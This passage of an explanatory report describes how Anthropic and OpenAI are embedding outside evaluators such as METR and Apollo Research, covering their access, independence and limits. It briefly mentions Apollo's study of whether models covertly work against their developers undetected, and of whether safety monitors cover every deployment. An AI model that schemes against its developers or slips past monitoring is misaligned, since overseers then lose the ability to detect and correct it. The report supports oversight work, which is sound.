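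Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is also due to test Anthropic's safeguards but does not appear to have published any results yet. Its independence is open to question. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

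METR has the deepest access. Six of its employees have company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction. METR cannot see customer data, so it could not search users' conversations for missed misuse, but it could still run a planted test, which does not need that data.

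OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards "during training and internal use". Apollo, for example, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Such work may improve monitoring in general, but none of the four assessors' announced tasks is to test whether customers can get help with a weapon.

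Critics also say the access is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

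For misuse safeguards, this kind of access matters most for measuring coverage and response times. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model, including whether its monitors cover every deployment and how it reacts to worrying behaviour. An outsider who tests only the finished model can learn little about either.

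Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims. Apollo wrote this for the risk that models secretly work against their developers, but the same approach would suit safeguard claims. No announced arrangement yet combines SecureBio's subject with METR's access. An evaluator with both could plant test requests on every route, trace what happened to each one in the company's records, and publish the totals without asking permission.
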